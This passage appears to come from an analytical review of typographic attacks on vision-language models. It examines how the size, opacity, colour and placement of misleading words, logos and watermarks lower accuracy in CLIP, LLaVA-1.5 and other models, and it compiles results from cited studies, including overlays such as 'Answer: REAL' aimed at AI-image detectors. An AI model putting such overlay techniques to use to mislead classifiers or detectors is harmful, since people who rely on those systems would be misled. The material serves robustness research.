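The circle also affected how CLIP classified people. The team had CLIP choose among positive descriptions such as "honest person", neutral ones such as "person", and criminal ones such as "thief" or "suspicious person". The images were 1,000 computer-generated faces and 1,352 people cropped from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The table shows the share of images that each version of CLIP matched to a criminal description.

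| Version of CLIP | Faces, no circle | Faces, circle | COCO, no circle | COCO, circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, larger input | 63.9% | 80.9% | 29.8% | 47.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 57.9% | 67.5% | 28.6% | 54.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 50.2% | 62.9% | 23.9% | 56.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 14.8% | 29.5% | 22.9% | 46.9% |
| RN50x16 | 52.9% | 47.7% | 43.0% | 46.9% |

The circle raised the rate by 10 to 32 points for the four vision transformers. For RN50x16, which uses a ResNet, it lowered the rate for faces and raised it slightly for COCO. Shtedritski and colleagues think the transformers may have learned the association from police footage and reports of missing people, where editors often circle someone, but they say they can't be certain.

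Drawn marks of any kind are rare in the data they could inspect. They trained a detector to look for them in 6 million images, checked the 10,000 most likely candidates by hand and found 70, or about 0.001% of the images. The detector will have missed some, but if the explanation is right, an association can have a visible effect even when it is rare in the training data.

It is less clear whether the effect depends on the mark being a red circle, because the experiment only compared a circle with no circle. A blue square might also have led the model to choose more criminal descriptions. As with the adjectives in *SLANT*, there is also no correct answer to whether an ordinary face belongs to a thief. Even without a circle, the version of CLIP in the top row chose a criminal description for almost two thirds of the artificial faces. The result is valuable because the researchers had chosen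 the circle for an unrelated task, not by searching for marks that make people look criminal, and it still changed many of the answers.

### Writing as a visual pattern

Whether an overlay counts as text also depends on whether the model can read it. Many "carton" images in ImageNet's training data have a Chinese watermark naming a carton factory or a contact person. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that classifiers had learned to use the watermark as a sign of a carton. When the researchers printed half-transparent Chinese characters meaning "shortcut" across the centre of every ImageNet validation image, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on real cartons rose by 40 points.

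This ResNet-50 is not a vision-language model. It learned from ImageNet's class labels and had no captions that could have taught it the meaning of Chinese words. The new watermark also said nothing about cartons. The characters must have worked as a visual pattern, much as the colours of a logo do. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) gives the results for other watermarks on the same network:

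| Watermark | Change in overall accuracy | Change in accuracy on cartons |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.6 points | +40 points |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12.3 | +34 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | −7.8 | +4 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.4 | +8 |
| Chinese, numbers one to six | −6.1 | +22 |
| English, first twelve letters | −5.5 | +4 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.7 | +18 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of the watermark matters rather than its content. They are right about the meaning of the words, but the appearance of the characters clearly matters. The Chinese numbers, which have simple shapes, did much less damage than the denser characters for "shortcut". The right-hand column is the better guide to the association with cartons, because hiding part of an image can lower overall accuracy but should not make cartons easier to recognise. In this column,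 all the East Asian scripts show a larger effect than English and Arabic. *Mark My Words* (2023) reports that Chinese watermarks also affect many other ImageNet classes in all the networks it covers.

The effect on CLIP was much smaller. Across three versions, zero-shot accuracy fell by 3.6 to 4.9 points, and the average probability of "carton" over all images rose by no more than 0.03 points. Most of the additional errors were therefore probably not "carton" predictions, and clutter over the middle of the picture may explain them better. Accuracy on real cartons rose by 12 to 16 points, which is only six to eight of the class's 50 images.

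The probabilities for those 50 images are more informative. They rose by 12 to 14 points in the two versions trained on LAION, a public collection of web images in which the researchers also found watermarked cartons, but by less than 2 points in the version trained on OpenAI's own data. This difference is consistent with the association coming from the training images.

CLIP can read English, but Goh's team found no case in which it connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. It could recognise scripts such as Chinese and Japanese, which activated neurons for the corresponding regions. This complicates the three-way division of overlays, because some of the effective graphics for "Japan" contain Japanese writing. The search classifies these as graphics with text, but for a model that can't read Japanese, the writing may function more as a symbol of Japan, like a flag, than as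 words.

### The strongest examples and the typical ones

The ranking by Qraitem and colleagues compares the most harmful overlays found by searching three separate pools, one for each kind of overlay. The most harmful overlay in a large pool will usually score higher than the most harmful in a small one, even if the two kinds are equally harmful on average. If the scores in both pools followed the same bell curve, the highest of 1,000 would lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 10,000 about 3.9. The paper does not give the sizes of the three pools, so some of the difference between text and symbols could come from pool size.

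According to the team's conference slides, the text their search found was more effective than the exact class names used in earlier typographic attacks. The search itself probably explains the difference, since "senors" is unlikely to be an inherently clearer sign of a senior than the word "senior". Each class has only one exact name, while the search could choose the best of many strings and then move it to the best position.

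A typical logo seems fairly harmless. In *SLANT*, Qraitem and colleagues replaced the selected logos with random ones from the same collection, and performance barely changed on any task. A typical word unrelated to the task also seems fairly harmless, at least to a strong model. Lee and colleagues' random words changed few of GPT-5.4's verdicts, whereas LLaVA-1.5 lost most of its accuracy on objects with the randomly chosen wrong class names that Cheng and colleagues used.

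The practical advantage of words may therefore be that a harmful one is easy to choose. Anyone who knows the classes can write the name of a wrong one, whereas finding a logo with the same effect requires searching through thousands. This does not show whether the words in a logo mislead models more than its picture does. Testing that would require erasing the words from the same logos, without changing their size or position, and comparing the results.

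Noever and Noever (2021) tested CLIP on the logo of Hawaiian Airlines, which shows a woman with a flower in her hair. The logo was the whole image rather than an overlay. With the airline's name, CLIP put it in a class related to planes, although the picture has no plane in it. Without the name, CLIP recognised neither a plane nor the flower. When they changed only the colours, the answer moved to unrelated classes such as "sea anemone". For this one logo, the words determined whether CLIP chose a plane-related class, but the colours also had a large influence on the result.

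## How does the area of an overlay change accuracy?

Larger overlays usually reduce accuracy more, but not in proportion to their area. When the overlay is text, much of the loss occurs within a narrow range of sizes, roughly where the letters become large enough for the vision encoder to recognize.

### Font size

These are the results that Cheng and colleagues report for the five font sizes on TypoD's object-recognition task:

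| Font size | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| 3 pixels | 81.2% | 97.6% |
| 6 pixels | 61.0% | 97.4% |
| 9 pixels | 47.6% | 94.8% |
| 12 pixels | 42.6% | 72.8% |
| 15 pixels | 40.0% | 62.2% |

Enlarging a word from 3 to 9 pixels multiplies its area by nine, but it lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy by less than 3 points. Enlarging it from 9 to 12 pixels adds only 78% to the area, but lowered accuracy by another 22 points. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy had already fallen by 50 points at 9 pixels, and it fell by less than 8 more at 15 pixels, even though the word's area nearly tripled.

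Legibility would explain this shape. When the letters are too small for the encoder to make out, the word is a smudge that supports no class, and a slightly larger smudge is not much worse. Once the letters are distinct, the word supports the wrong answer and accuracy drops sharply. Enlarging it further doesn't change the word, so the curve flattens. InstructBLIP's results show the flat start and the steep fall, and LLaVA-1.5's show the levelling off. InstructBLIP was still losing accuracy at 15 pixels, the largest size tested, so larger letters might have reduced its accuracy considerably more.

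LLaVA-1.5 has a clearer threshold in the other three tasks (naming colours, counting and commonsense reasoning). It lost 2 to 5 points in each with 6-pixel letters and 22 to 32 points with 9-pixel letters. InstructBLIP's losses became large only above 9 pixels in all four tasks. Cheng and colleagues write that 6-pixel text can still cause an 11% drop in accuracy, but this figure doesn't describe either model well, since at that size LLaVA-1.5 lost 37 points on objects and InstructBLIP lost at most about 2 points on any task.

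### Does input resolution explain the different thresholds?

A model rescales each picture to a fixed size before processing it. LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes images 336 pixels wide, while InstructBLIP normally takes 224. In a photograph 448 pixels wide, a letter 15 pixels high shrinks to about 11 pixels for LLaVA-1.5 and 7.5 for InstructBLIP. If nothing else mattered, a letter should affect InstructBLIP as much as a letter two thirds as high affects LLaVA-1.5.

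Cheng and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their results allow a rough version of it. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost when text was added. The values for LLaVA-1.5 at 10 pixels are estimates, interpolated linearly between its results at 9 and 12 pixels.

| Task | LLaVA-1.5, 6 pixels | InstructBLIP, 9 pixels | LLaVA-1.5, 10 pixels | InstructBLIP, 15 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
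| Naming colours | 3.6 | −1.2 | 23.4 | 28.2 |
| Counting | 2.0 | 3.4 | 28.8 | 29.5 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 5.0 | 1.4 | 33.2 | 29.2 |
| Recognising objects | 36.8 | 3.0 | 51.9 | 35.6 |

In the top three rows, the models match fairly well once the letters are scaled, so resolution could account for most of the difference in threshold there. It clearly can't for the object task, where LLaVA-1.5 lost 17 points even with 3-pixel letters, which a person could barely read. It's not obvious why the same letters had so little effect in the other tasks.

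This is an inference from two models that differ in more than resolution. LLaVA-1.5 had the larger language model in this test. The encoders may differ too, but papers disagree about which one InstructBLIP uses. Cheng and colleagues list a version of CLIP's ViT-L, whereas *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists a ViT-g.

SCAM allows a cleaner comparison because Westerhoff and colleagues tested several contrastive models in versions that differ mainly in input size. The percentages are accuracies on the photographs with handwritten notes.

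| Model | Input width | Smaller input | Larger input |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L-14 | 224, 336 | 40.1% | 33.9% |
| CLIPA ViT-L-14 | 224, 336 | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| CLIPA ViT-H-14 | 224, 336 | 64.7% | 61.2% |
| CLIPA ViT-bigG-14 | 224, 336 | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 224, 512 | 81.4% | 85.7% |
| SigLIP ViT-L-16 | 256, 384 | 86.5% | 87.3% |
| SigLIP SO400M-14 | 224, 384 | 84.1% | 85.4% |

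The larger input made three of the models easier to mislead and four slightly harder. So higher resolution is not harmful in general, which makes sense because it also gives the model a sharper view of the object. In the three models that got worse, accuracy fell less with printed words than with handwritten ones (0.2 versus 6.3 points for OpenAI's model). Perhaps the print was already legible at 224 pixels and only the handwriting needed the extra detail.

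Most of SCAM's notes may be too large to reveal a threshold. A better test would compare the two input sizes on only the photographs with the smallest notes.

### Why area does not determine legibility

Two words can cover the same area with letters of very different heights. Suppose each letter is 0.6 times as wide as it is high, and the word fills 1% of an image 224 pixels square, which is about 500 pixels. The letters in "KID" would then be 17 pixels high, and those in "Retirement" only 9. Both words are among the effective overlays in the search by Qraitem and colleagues. Based on the font sizes in TypoD, an increase from 9 to 17 pixels would take the effect on InstructBLIP from almost none to very large. A logo of the same area can be even harder to read, because a picture or blank margin takes up some of the space.

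Sharpness also affects accuracy. To test it separately from size, Zhang and colleagues drew random numbers on a white background at heights of roughly 2 to 20 pixels, then enlarged them all to the same size. All five open generative models they tested read the numbers much better as the original height rose from 4 to 8 pixels, but hardly improved beyond that. The researchers also found numbers drawn below 8 pixels hard to read. A word enlarged from a tiny original can therefore cover much of an image and still be illegible.

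They then kept the sharpness constant and enlarged the numbers by up to 5.5 times. LLaVA-1.5 did about equally well at every size, whereas InstructBLIP improved gradually as the numbers grew. This fits the font-size results, in which small letters misled LLaVA-1.5 but not InstructBLIP. However, the two experiments measure different things, since a model can read a word correctly and still give the right answer about the object.

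Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger text is easier to read partly because it covers more patches, which gives the transformer more vectors to combine. The text's position on the patch grid also matters, since a patch boundary can cut through a letter. Shifting a small word by a few pixels could therefore change how well a model reads it, even though its area stays the same.

They also sorted the target texts in TextVQA, a set of questions about text in ordinary photographs, by size after scaling the images to 224 by 224 pixels. The boxes around the smallest fifth covered 26 to 80 pixels, at most 0.16% of the image, and those around the largest fifth covered at least 698 pixels, or 1.4%. An overlay covering 1% of the image would be larger than at least three fifths of these texts. Accuracy differed between size groups by 22 points for BLIP-2, an older generative model, and by 9 for GPT-4V.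 Some of this difference may come from clutter, because the images with the smallest targets had about twice as many other words as those with the largest.

The 2021 attacks also varied widely in success, although they covered nearly the same share of pixels. The best ones in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* succeeded on 97% of images and changed around 7% of the pixels. The researchers printed each word eight times, so a single copy changed only about 1% of the pixels. They kept the layout fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how many copies they needed or how small the letters could have been.

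### Larger notes in photographs

SCAM shows that size also matters in photographs of real sticky notes. Westerhoff and colleagues recorded the share of each photograph that the note fills. They report that accuracy, averaged over 99 contrastive models, falls as this share rises, and they describe the correlation as strong. The average includes weak models, so it probably understates the effect on good ones.

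But some of the fall in accuracy could come from the kind of object in the photograph rather than from the note. Sticky notes are all roughly the same size, so a note fills more of the picture when the camera is closer, and people move closer to photograph a key than a bench. Photographs in which the note fills more of the picture therefore probably show smaller objects on average.

The results with blank notes weaken this explanation somewhat. Good models recognised nearly all the objects when the notes were blank, so objects next to large notes can't be much harder to recognise. The correct label could still lead the written word by a smaller margin for these objects, which a two-way accuracy of 99% would not reveal. The area of the note is also only a rough guide to the size of the writing, since a large note can have a small word on it. Printing the same word at several sizes on the same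 blank note would avoid both problems.

### Shrinking words, logos and symbols

Qraitem and colleagues shrank all three kinds of overlay from their standard setting, a shrink factor of 10, to a factor of 40, and every kind became less effective. They report in the supplement that wordless symbols lost their effect fastest and text kept the most of its effect.

One plausible reason is that a small word keeps its meaning as long as it is legible, while many of the symbols seem to work through colour, and a smaller patch of colour contributes less to the image. The search method may also be a reason, because it selected the overlays that worked best at the standard size. A search among smaller symbols might have found others that work better when small.

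How small these overlays were depends on whether the standard setting, a tenth of the "image size", refers to each side or to the area. On a 224-pixel image with 14-pixel patches there are 256 patches of 196 pixels each, and the two readings give very different results for a square overlay:

| | A tenth of each side | A tenth of the area |
|---|---|---|
| Area fraction | 1% | 10% |
| Width | 22 pixels | 71 pixels |
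| Area in patches | 2.6 | 25.6 |
| Patches it touches | 4 to 9 | 36 to 49 |
| Width at a factor of 40 | 5.6 pixels | 35 pixels |
| Area in patches at a factor of 40 | 0.16 | 6.4 |

An overlay usually touches more patches than its area would fill, because its edges rarely line up with the patch grid. Even a logo that covers 1% of the image changes at least four patches.

A tenth of the area is the much more likely meaning. If the overlays were only 22 pixels wide, each letter of "senors" would be less than 4 pixels wide, and less than 1 at the smallest size, a factor of 40. No encoder could read that, yet Qraitem and colleagues conclude that barely visible text still poses a considerable threat. With a tenth of the area, the letters would be about 12 pixels wide at the standard size and 6 at the smallest. They might also have set only the height to a tenth and let the width depend on the text.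 A six-letter word would then cover about 3% of the image and be legible at the standard size, but hardly at the smallest.

If the 10% figure is right, the reported success rates of up to 90% come from overlays that are large compared with text in ordinary photographs, and even the smallest overlays tested covered 2.5% of the image. The test would then provide little evidence about a logo that covers 1%.

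### The same size in different places

An overlay of constant size can do more or less harm depending on where it is. In TypoD's grid of positions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on objects varied by 24 points and InstructBLIP's by only 8. With 500 images per cell, chance could account for much of InstructBLIP's range. For LLaVA-1.5, the difference lies mostly between columns. The table averages its accuracy over the four rows:

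| Task | No text | Column 1 (left) | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 97.8% | 58.0% | 46.5% | 42.6% | 61.2% |
| Naming colours | 89.5% | 81.2% | 67.6% | 66.2% | 83.3% |
| Commonsense reasoning | 88.3% | 57.7% | 50.4% | 49.2% | 59.5% |

On objects, the four row averages differ by only about 6 points, while the column averages differ by almost 19. If words near the middle did more harm simply because the object is there, the top and bottom rows should be about as harmless as the outer columns.

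Cropping could explain the pattern. CLIP's standard preprocessing scales the shorter side of an image to the input size and keeps the central square. In a 4:3 landscape photograph, this cuts an eighth of the width from each side, which is half of each outer column. Words there would often lose letters. LLaVA-1.5 can pad images to a square instead of cropping them, so this explanation applies only if the team used cropping. The columns hardly differed in the counting task, where the printed text was only a number.

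The web artifacts were most effective at the top centre, but the TypoD results don't show that this position is effective in general. When naming colours, LLaVA-1.5 scored about 75% with the word in either of the two middle cells of the top row, and between 57% and 60% with it in either of the two middle cells of the bottom row. InstructBLIP also did worst with words in the bottom row in three of the four tasks, although the differences were small.

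The tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Three of the five that Qraitem and colleagues used involve photographs of faces, where the top edge is often empty. Their search chose the best position for each overlay, so the same logo in a random place would probably need to be larger to mislead a model as often.

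## How does the transparency of an overlay change accuracy?

More transparent overlays usually harm accuracy less, but how much less varies by model, task and background. Some models respond to letters at 80% opacity as strongly as to solid ones, and in some tasks even letters at 20% opacity cause many errors. Much of this variation probably comes from the background, which affects how visible the letters are at a given opacity.

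### Five levels of opacity

To test opacity, Cheng and colleagues printed the wrong answers on TypoD's images at five levels. These are the two models' accuracies in percent:

| Task | Model | No text | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | LLaVA-1.5 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 86.8 | 50.8 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| | InstructBLIP | 97.8 | 94.8 | 88.1 | 80.8 | 69.8 | 61.6 |
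| Naming colours | LLaVA-1.5 | 89.5 | 69.5 | 64.2 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| | InstructBLIP | 86.8 | 76.3 | 71.1 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 56.3 |
| Counting | LLaVA-1.5 | 74.4 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 47.6 | 39.7 | 35.3 |
| | InstructBLIP | 84.2 | 76.3 | 71.9 | 66.8 | 58.7 | 52.1 |
| Commonsense reasoning | LLaVA-1.5 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 64.2 | 56.9 | 51.9 | 48.5 |
| | InstructBLIP | 83.3 | 80.5 | 74.7 | 67.0 | 57.8 | 52.1 |

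The faintest text barely changed LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on objects. Its accuracy fell 36 points between 40% and 60% opacity, and hardly at all after 80%. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell 7 to 11 points at every step from 20% upwards, with no sign of levelling off. Font size produced a similar contrast between the two models.

LLaVA-1.5 has no such safe level on the other tasks. At 20% opacity it had already lost 20 points on colours, 8 on counting and 9 on reasoning. The loss on colours was two thirds of the loss from solid text.

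It's not obvious why objects are different. A wrong colour might be a more plausible answer than a randomly chosen wrong object, so a weaker hint would be enough to mislead the model. But the smallest letters reduced accuracy much more on objects than on colours, which doesn't fit this explanation. The backgrounds may also have differed between the tasks.

Hiding part of the image can hardly explain a loss of 20 points at 20% opacity, because the photograph under the letters keeps 80% of its contrast. If two neighbouring pixels have the values $x_1$ and $x_2$, blending a letter of a single colour over them at opacity $\alpha$ leaves a difference of $(1-\alpha)(x_1-x_2)$.

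The paper contains two errors about opacity. It gives the lowest opacity as 25% in its description of the dataset and 20% in its results. The correct figure is probably 20%, since the tables use it and it gives five equal steps up to 100%. The paper also reports that text at 20% opacity reduced accuracy by 16.6% and that 6-pixel text reduced it by 11%, but neither figure matches the object results for that setting. In those results, LLaVA-1.5 lost 16.6 points with 3-pixel letters and 11.0 points at 40% opacity. At 20% opacity, one model lost 0.2 points and the other lost 3, so quoting the 16.6% figure would greatly overstate the effect of faint text on object recognition.

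### Why opacity is not visibility

The blending formula implies that an overlay of value $a$ changes a pixel of value $x$ by $\alpha(a-x)$. The table gives the size of this change, in levels out of 255, for white and black text on three backgrounds:

| Background | White, 20% | White, solid | Black, 20% | Black, solid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark grey (30) | 45 | 225 | 6 | 30 |
| Medium grey (100) | 31 | 155 | 20 | 100 |
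| Pale grey (230) | 5 | 25 | 46 | 230 |

White text at 20% opacity stands out more on medium grey than solid white text does on pale grey.

This also affects the shape of the curves. Suppose a model can read a word only if the letters differ from the background by at least $d$ levels. The opacity it needs is then

$$\alpha^* = \frac{d}{|a-x|}.$$

If $d$ is 20, white text needs an opacity of 13% on a background with a brightness of 100, and 80% on a background of 230. On a background of 240, even solid white text falls short of $d$. Each photograph could have a sharp threshold, but accuracy averaged over hundreds of photographs would change gradually with opacity.

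A model that needs more contrast would also have a more gradual slope. In an invented example, solid white text differs from the background by 100 to 200 levels, depending on the photograph. If the model needs a difference of $d = 50$ levels, its thresholds lie between 25% and 50% opacity. If it needs $d = 100$, they lie between 50% and 100%. This could explain why LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on objects falls steeply and then levels off, while InstructBLIP's is still falling at full opacity, although a real model probably has no single cut-off.

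Lee and colleagues avoided the worst of the problem in their test with real and AI-generated images. They chose black or white text according to the brightness of the local background. If the switch comes at medium grey, solid text always differs from the background by at least about 127 levels, and text at 20% opacity by at least 25. The attack success rates below are averages for two specialised detectors, four kinds of overlay and both directions of attack:

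| Opacity | 5% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 12.5% | 24.4% | 30.4% | 33.4% | 34.1% | 34.3% |

The overlays were 71% as effective at 20% opacity as at 95%. For LLaVA-1.5 on TypoD's objects, the same ratio was close to zero. Guaranteed contrast is one likely reason for the difference, but the models and tasks also differ.

The averages include logos and overlays that dictate an answer, such as "Answer: REAL", so they don't describe misleading labels alone. The result at 5% also needs some caution because Lee and colleagues started from images that both detectors had judged correctly, and any small change can turn a borderline correct judgment into an error. The opacity test didn't include random text, so we can't tell how many of the flips at 5% came from the words' meaning.

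### Does contrast explain the effect of colour?

If visibility is what counts, the most harmful colour should depend on the background. TypoD allows a rough test, because Cheng and colleagues printed the same wrong answers in 23 colours. They also built a fifth task, in which the image shows an arithmetic problem and the overlay is a wrong number. The table gives accuracies for six of the colours, with LLaVA-1.5 first and InstructBLIP second:

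| Colour of the text | Objects | Counting | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 38.6%, 64.4% | 38.7%, 54.2% | 40.2%, 28.1% |
| Light yellow | 37.8%, 65.6% | 34.0%, 56.3% | 23.6%, 17.6% |
| Dark orange | 58.8%, 84.2% | 38.7%, 54.0% | 15.4%, 14.0% |
| Dark yellow | 57.6%, 86.0% | 39.5%, 57.6% | 13.0%, 14.5% |
| Dark blue | 44.6%, 73.8% | 26.6%, 41.3% | 14.0%, 14.8% |
| Black | 42.0%, 72.0% | 24.2%, 37.1% | 12.8%, 14.4% |

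For objects, white and light yellow did about the most damage, black did somewhat less, and dark orange and dark yellow did the least. This is roughly what contrast predicts. The average ImageNet pixel is a little darker than medium grey, so white differs from it most, black slightly less, and colours of medium brightness least. Largely the same colours harm both models, with a correlation of about 0.86 across all 23 colours, so the pattern isn't just chance.

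Black was the most harmful colour in the counting task, and white was one of the least harmful for LLaVA-1.5. Pale backgrounds would explain the reversal, and they are common in product photographs, clip art and other web pictures of things that are easy to count.

The results are most striking for arithmetic, where white text left LLaVA-1.5 with 40.2% accuracy, compared with 10% to 24% for every other colour. Solid letters 3 pixels high left it with 43.9%, so white text seems to have been almost as harmless as tiny text, probably because the background was also white.

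That would also explain the opacity results for arithmetic. LLaVA-1.5 scored almost the same with the wrong number at 20% opacity (15.2%) as with a solid one (12.4%). The number can't have been white, because a solid white number would be invisible on a white page and do no harm. If it was black, then at 20% opacity it still differed from the page by 51 brightness levels, more than white text at that opacity could differ from most photographs.

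Cheng and colleagues don't give the exact colour values, so readers can't calculate the contrast of "dark orange" in each image. A calculation based on brightness would also miss contrast that comes from colour. For example, red letters can be easy to see on equally bright green grass because the two differ strongly in the red and green channels.

Colour can also affect models through its associations. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had four generative models judge whether short sentences shown as images were positive, neutral or negative. Printing the positive words in green or blue moved Qwen2-VL's average judgement by up to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, but moved those of the two LLaVA models by no more than 0.06. Colour therefore seems to affect LLaVA in TypoD mainly through contrast, while a model such as Qwen2-VL might respond to the colour itself.

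Cheng and colleagues suggest that an attacker could pick a colour that merges with the background so that people don't notice the text. In their own results, however, the colours that probably blended in best did the least harm. An attacker might accept this weaker effect, since LLaVA-1.5 still lost 39 points on objects with dark orange text.

### Fading words, logos and symbols

Tests on photographs with words on them provide little evidence about logos. Qraitem and colleagues faded all three kinds of web artifact from fully opaque to an opacity of 0.1, and all became less effective. Text kept the most of its effect, while wordless symbols weakened fastest, as they also did when made smaller. The supplement plots the success rates but does not state their values.

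The symbols were the least effective overlays to begin with, so a larger initial effect can't explain their steeper decline. Colour may explain it, as it may explain the effect of size. If a red logo with RGB values (220, 20, 20) is overlaid on a grey wall (128, 128, 128) at 20% opacity, the result is about (146, 106, 106), a dull pinkish grey. A model that links red with Japan would get a much weaker signal from that colour. A letter also loses contrast, but it keeps its shape. The search may have contributed too, because it picked the symbols that worked best when solid.

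A change in the set of test images probably didn't cause the decline in accuracy. The masking check depends on where the overlay would go, not on its opacity, so the test images are the same at every opacity level if the overlay's size and position stay fixed.

At an opacity of 0.1, black text is about 25 brightness levels darker than a white background and 10 levels darker than a medium grey one. Text on the white background is faint but readable, so the team's conclusion that barely visible text is still a threat is believable for some images. The number of such images depends on their backgrounds, and the experiment averages across backgrounds.

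More opaque text also has a stronger effect on image generators. In *Not Just Text*, printing "hat" on the input picture at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% opacity raised the CLIP similarity score between the generated picture and the word by an average of 1.42, 3.22, 5.25 and 5.76 points, respectively.

### Watermarks on documents

Watermarks are the most common half-transparent overlays. Xu, Wang and colleagues tested them on 100 images of text pages, charts and tables in *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?* (2025). Four generative models answered multiple-choice questions about each document, with and without a black watermark. The team kept the transparency at 0.5 throughout, so the experiment measures the effect of a typical watermark but not how accuracy changes with transparency.

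Xu and colleagues report each loss as a share of the original accuracy, so a fall from 50% to 32% would count as a 36% loss. The largest loss in their main tests was 36%, for InternVL-2.5 on chart questions with several correct answers. Qwen2.5-VL lost no accuracy on text pages and tables, and at most 8% on charts.

Xu and colleagues also changed what the watermark contained. The word "MARK" lowered accuracy by an average of 14%, the symbols "###" by 13%, and a plain rectangle in the same place by 9%. They conclude that a watermark does more harm through its meaning than by covering the page. But "###" has hardly any meaning and lowered accuracy almost as much as the word, so the additional loss compared with the rectangle may come from shapes that resemble writing.

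The rectangle is also a weak control for the effect of covering content. The team kept the transparency constant across the three versions, so the rectangle was probably half-transparent too. Under a black overlay at 50% opacity, white paper becomes a medium grey of about 127 and black print stays at 0, so the print loses half its contrast but stays visible. A solid rectangle would have hidden the print and might have reduced accuracy much more.

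Watermark colour made little difference. Xu and colleagues tested this on only one model and report average drops of 19% for black watermarks, 20% for red and 22% for green. They suggest that modern models attend to meaning more than to pixel values, which would be hard to reconcile with the results from TypoD. Contrast offers a simpler explanation. All three colours stand out clearly from white paper at 50% opacity, so switching between them shouldn't matter much. The drops also differed widely between document types, and the sets of images were small.

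These are errors in answering questions about documents, a different task from classifying a photograph. "MARK" is not one of the answer options, so it can't pull the model towards a particular wrong answer as "taxi" does beside a clock. It also competes with other text that the model has to read to answer.

Fading the text that a model needs can also make other words more influential. Ide and colleagues printed passages in six shades from near-black to near-white on a white page, together with a question. They left one misleading word in black. With the palest text, which differed from the page by only 15 levels, IDEFICS2's answers contained the misleading word 36% of the time, compared with 24% when the passage was almost black. The rate for one LLaVA model rose from 19% to 25%, another stayed between 24% and 27%, and Qwen2-VL never exceeded 6%. Visibility relative to the other text in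 the image can therefore matter as well as visibility against the background. (Sharpness may play a part too, since models given two legible layers of text read only one of them in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026).)

### Small and faint at the same time

A small, pale logo in the corner is more typical of real photographs than a large pale one or a small solid one. There is a good reason to expect the two properties to compound. Shrinking a photograph to the model's input size blends thin strokes with their surroundings. If a stroke is $w$ pixels wide and each new pixel averages over a width of $r$ old ones, with $r$ larger than $w$, then the stroke changes the new pixel by only

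$$\alpha\,\frac{w}{r}\,(a-x).$$

Shrinking a photograph to half its width halves the contrast of a one-pixel-wide stroke, so at 40% opacity the stroke becomes as faint as a thicker one at 20%. For thin strokes, shrinking the image therefore acts like lowering the opacity, and the two effects multiply.

None of these classification experiments shows how large the combined effect is. Cheng and colleagues varied one property at a time, as did Lee and colleagues. Qraitem and colleagues tested both size and fading but report no results for the combination. Wang and colleagues printed all their words in solid yellow.

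Ide and colleagues ran the closest thing to a joint test, showing models single words at several font sizes and many levels of contrast. Reading accuracy rose sharply within a narrow range of contrast, and that range varied with the model and the font size. *AIRRI* (2026), which presents a design for text that people can read and machines can't, also reports a threshold. Varying the opacity of the letters hardly disturbed automated reading until the strongest setting, which also made the text noticeably harder for people to read. Both studies tested reading, so their results don't directly predict classification accuracy.

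A joint test of letter size and opacity could show how their effects combine, and TypoD's results provide estimates for three possibilities. On objects, LLaVA-1.5 lost 58 points of accuracy when the letters were large and solid, about 37 when they were solid but only 6 pixels, and 11 when they were 15 pixels at 40% opacity. If only the more limiting property mattered, 6-pixel letters at 40% opacity would lower accuracy by about 11 points. If each property removed a fixed share of the effect, the loss would be about 7. If the letters became too small and faint for the model to read, the loss would be close to zero. Testing every combination of the five sizes and five opacities on all 1,570 images would take 39,250 altered images, about half as many as Cheng and colleagues made to test the properties separately.

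## Why are some models misled more than others?

When Westerhoff and colleagues tested models on SCAM's photographs of objects with misleading handwritten sticky notes, a large ResNet version of OpenAI's CLIP chose the right object in 32% of the photographs and GPT-4o in 97%. Both scored about 99% when the notes were blank. Training data seems to explain much of the variation among contrastive models. In generative models, the language model behind the encoder also has a large effect on how easily they are misled.

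### Captions that repeat the words in the image

Contrastive training rewards a model for reading whenever captions repeat words that are visible in the image. Suppose a batch contains twenty photographs of mugs, and one mug has "Emily" printed on it. If the caption for that photograph is "Emily mug", a model that can read the name can match the caption to the photograph, while a model that only recognises mugs has to guess among the twenty.

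In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured how often captions repeat words visible in the image in LAION-2B, a public collection of about 2 billion captioned web images. They ran text-recognition software on all the images and found text in 54.6%. At least one visible word also appeared in the caption for a third of all the images, or 61% of those containing text. The paper's introduction says that over 90% of captions share a word with the image, which doesn't match these counts. On average, about 15% of a caption's words were visible in the image, or 30% if near matches are counted to allow for misread letters.

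CLIP may be one reason so many captions repeat the text in their images, because LAION-2B includes only pairs that OpenAI's CLIP gave a similarity score of at least 0.28. Lin's team tested how much visible text adds to this score. Images with text had an average similarity of 0.336 to their captions. Painting over the words that the caption repeated lowered the average to 0.299, while painting over areas where other images had text left it at 0.334. At CLIP's usual scale factor of 100, a drop of 0.0365 divides the odds of the right caption against any one rival by about 38, if the rival's score stays the same.

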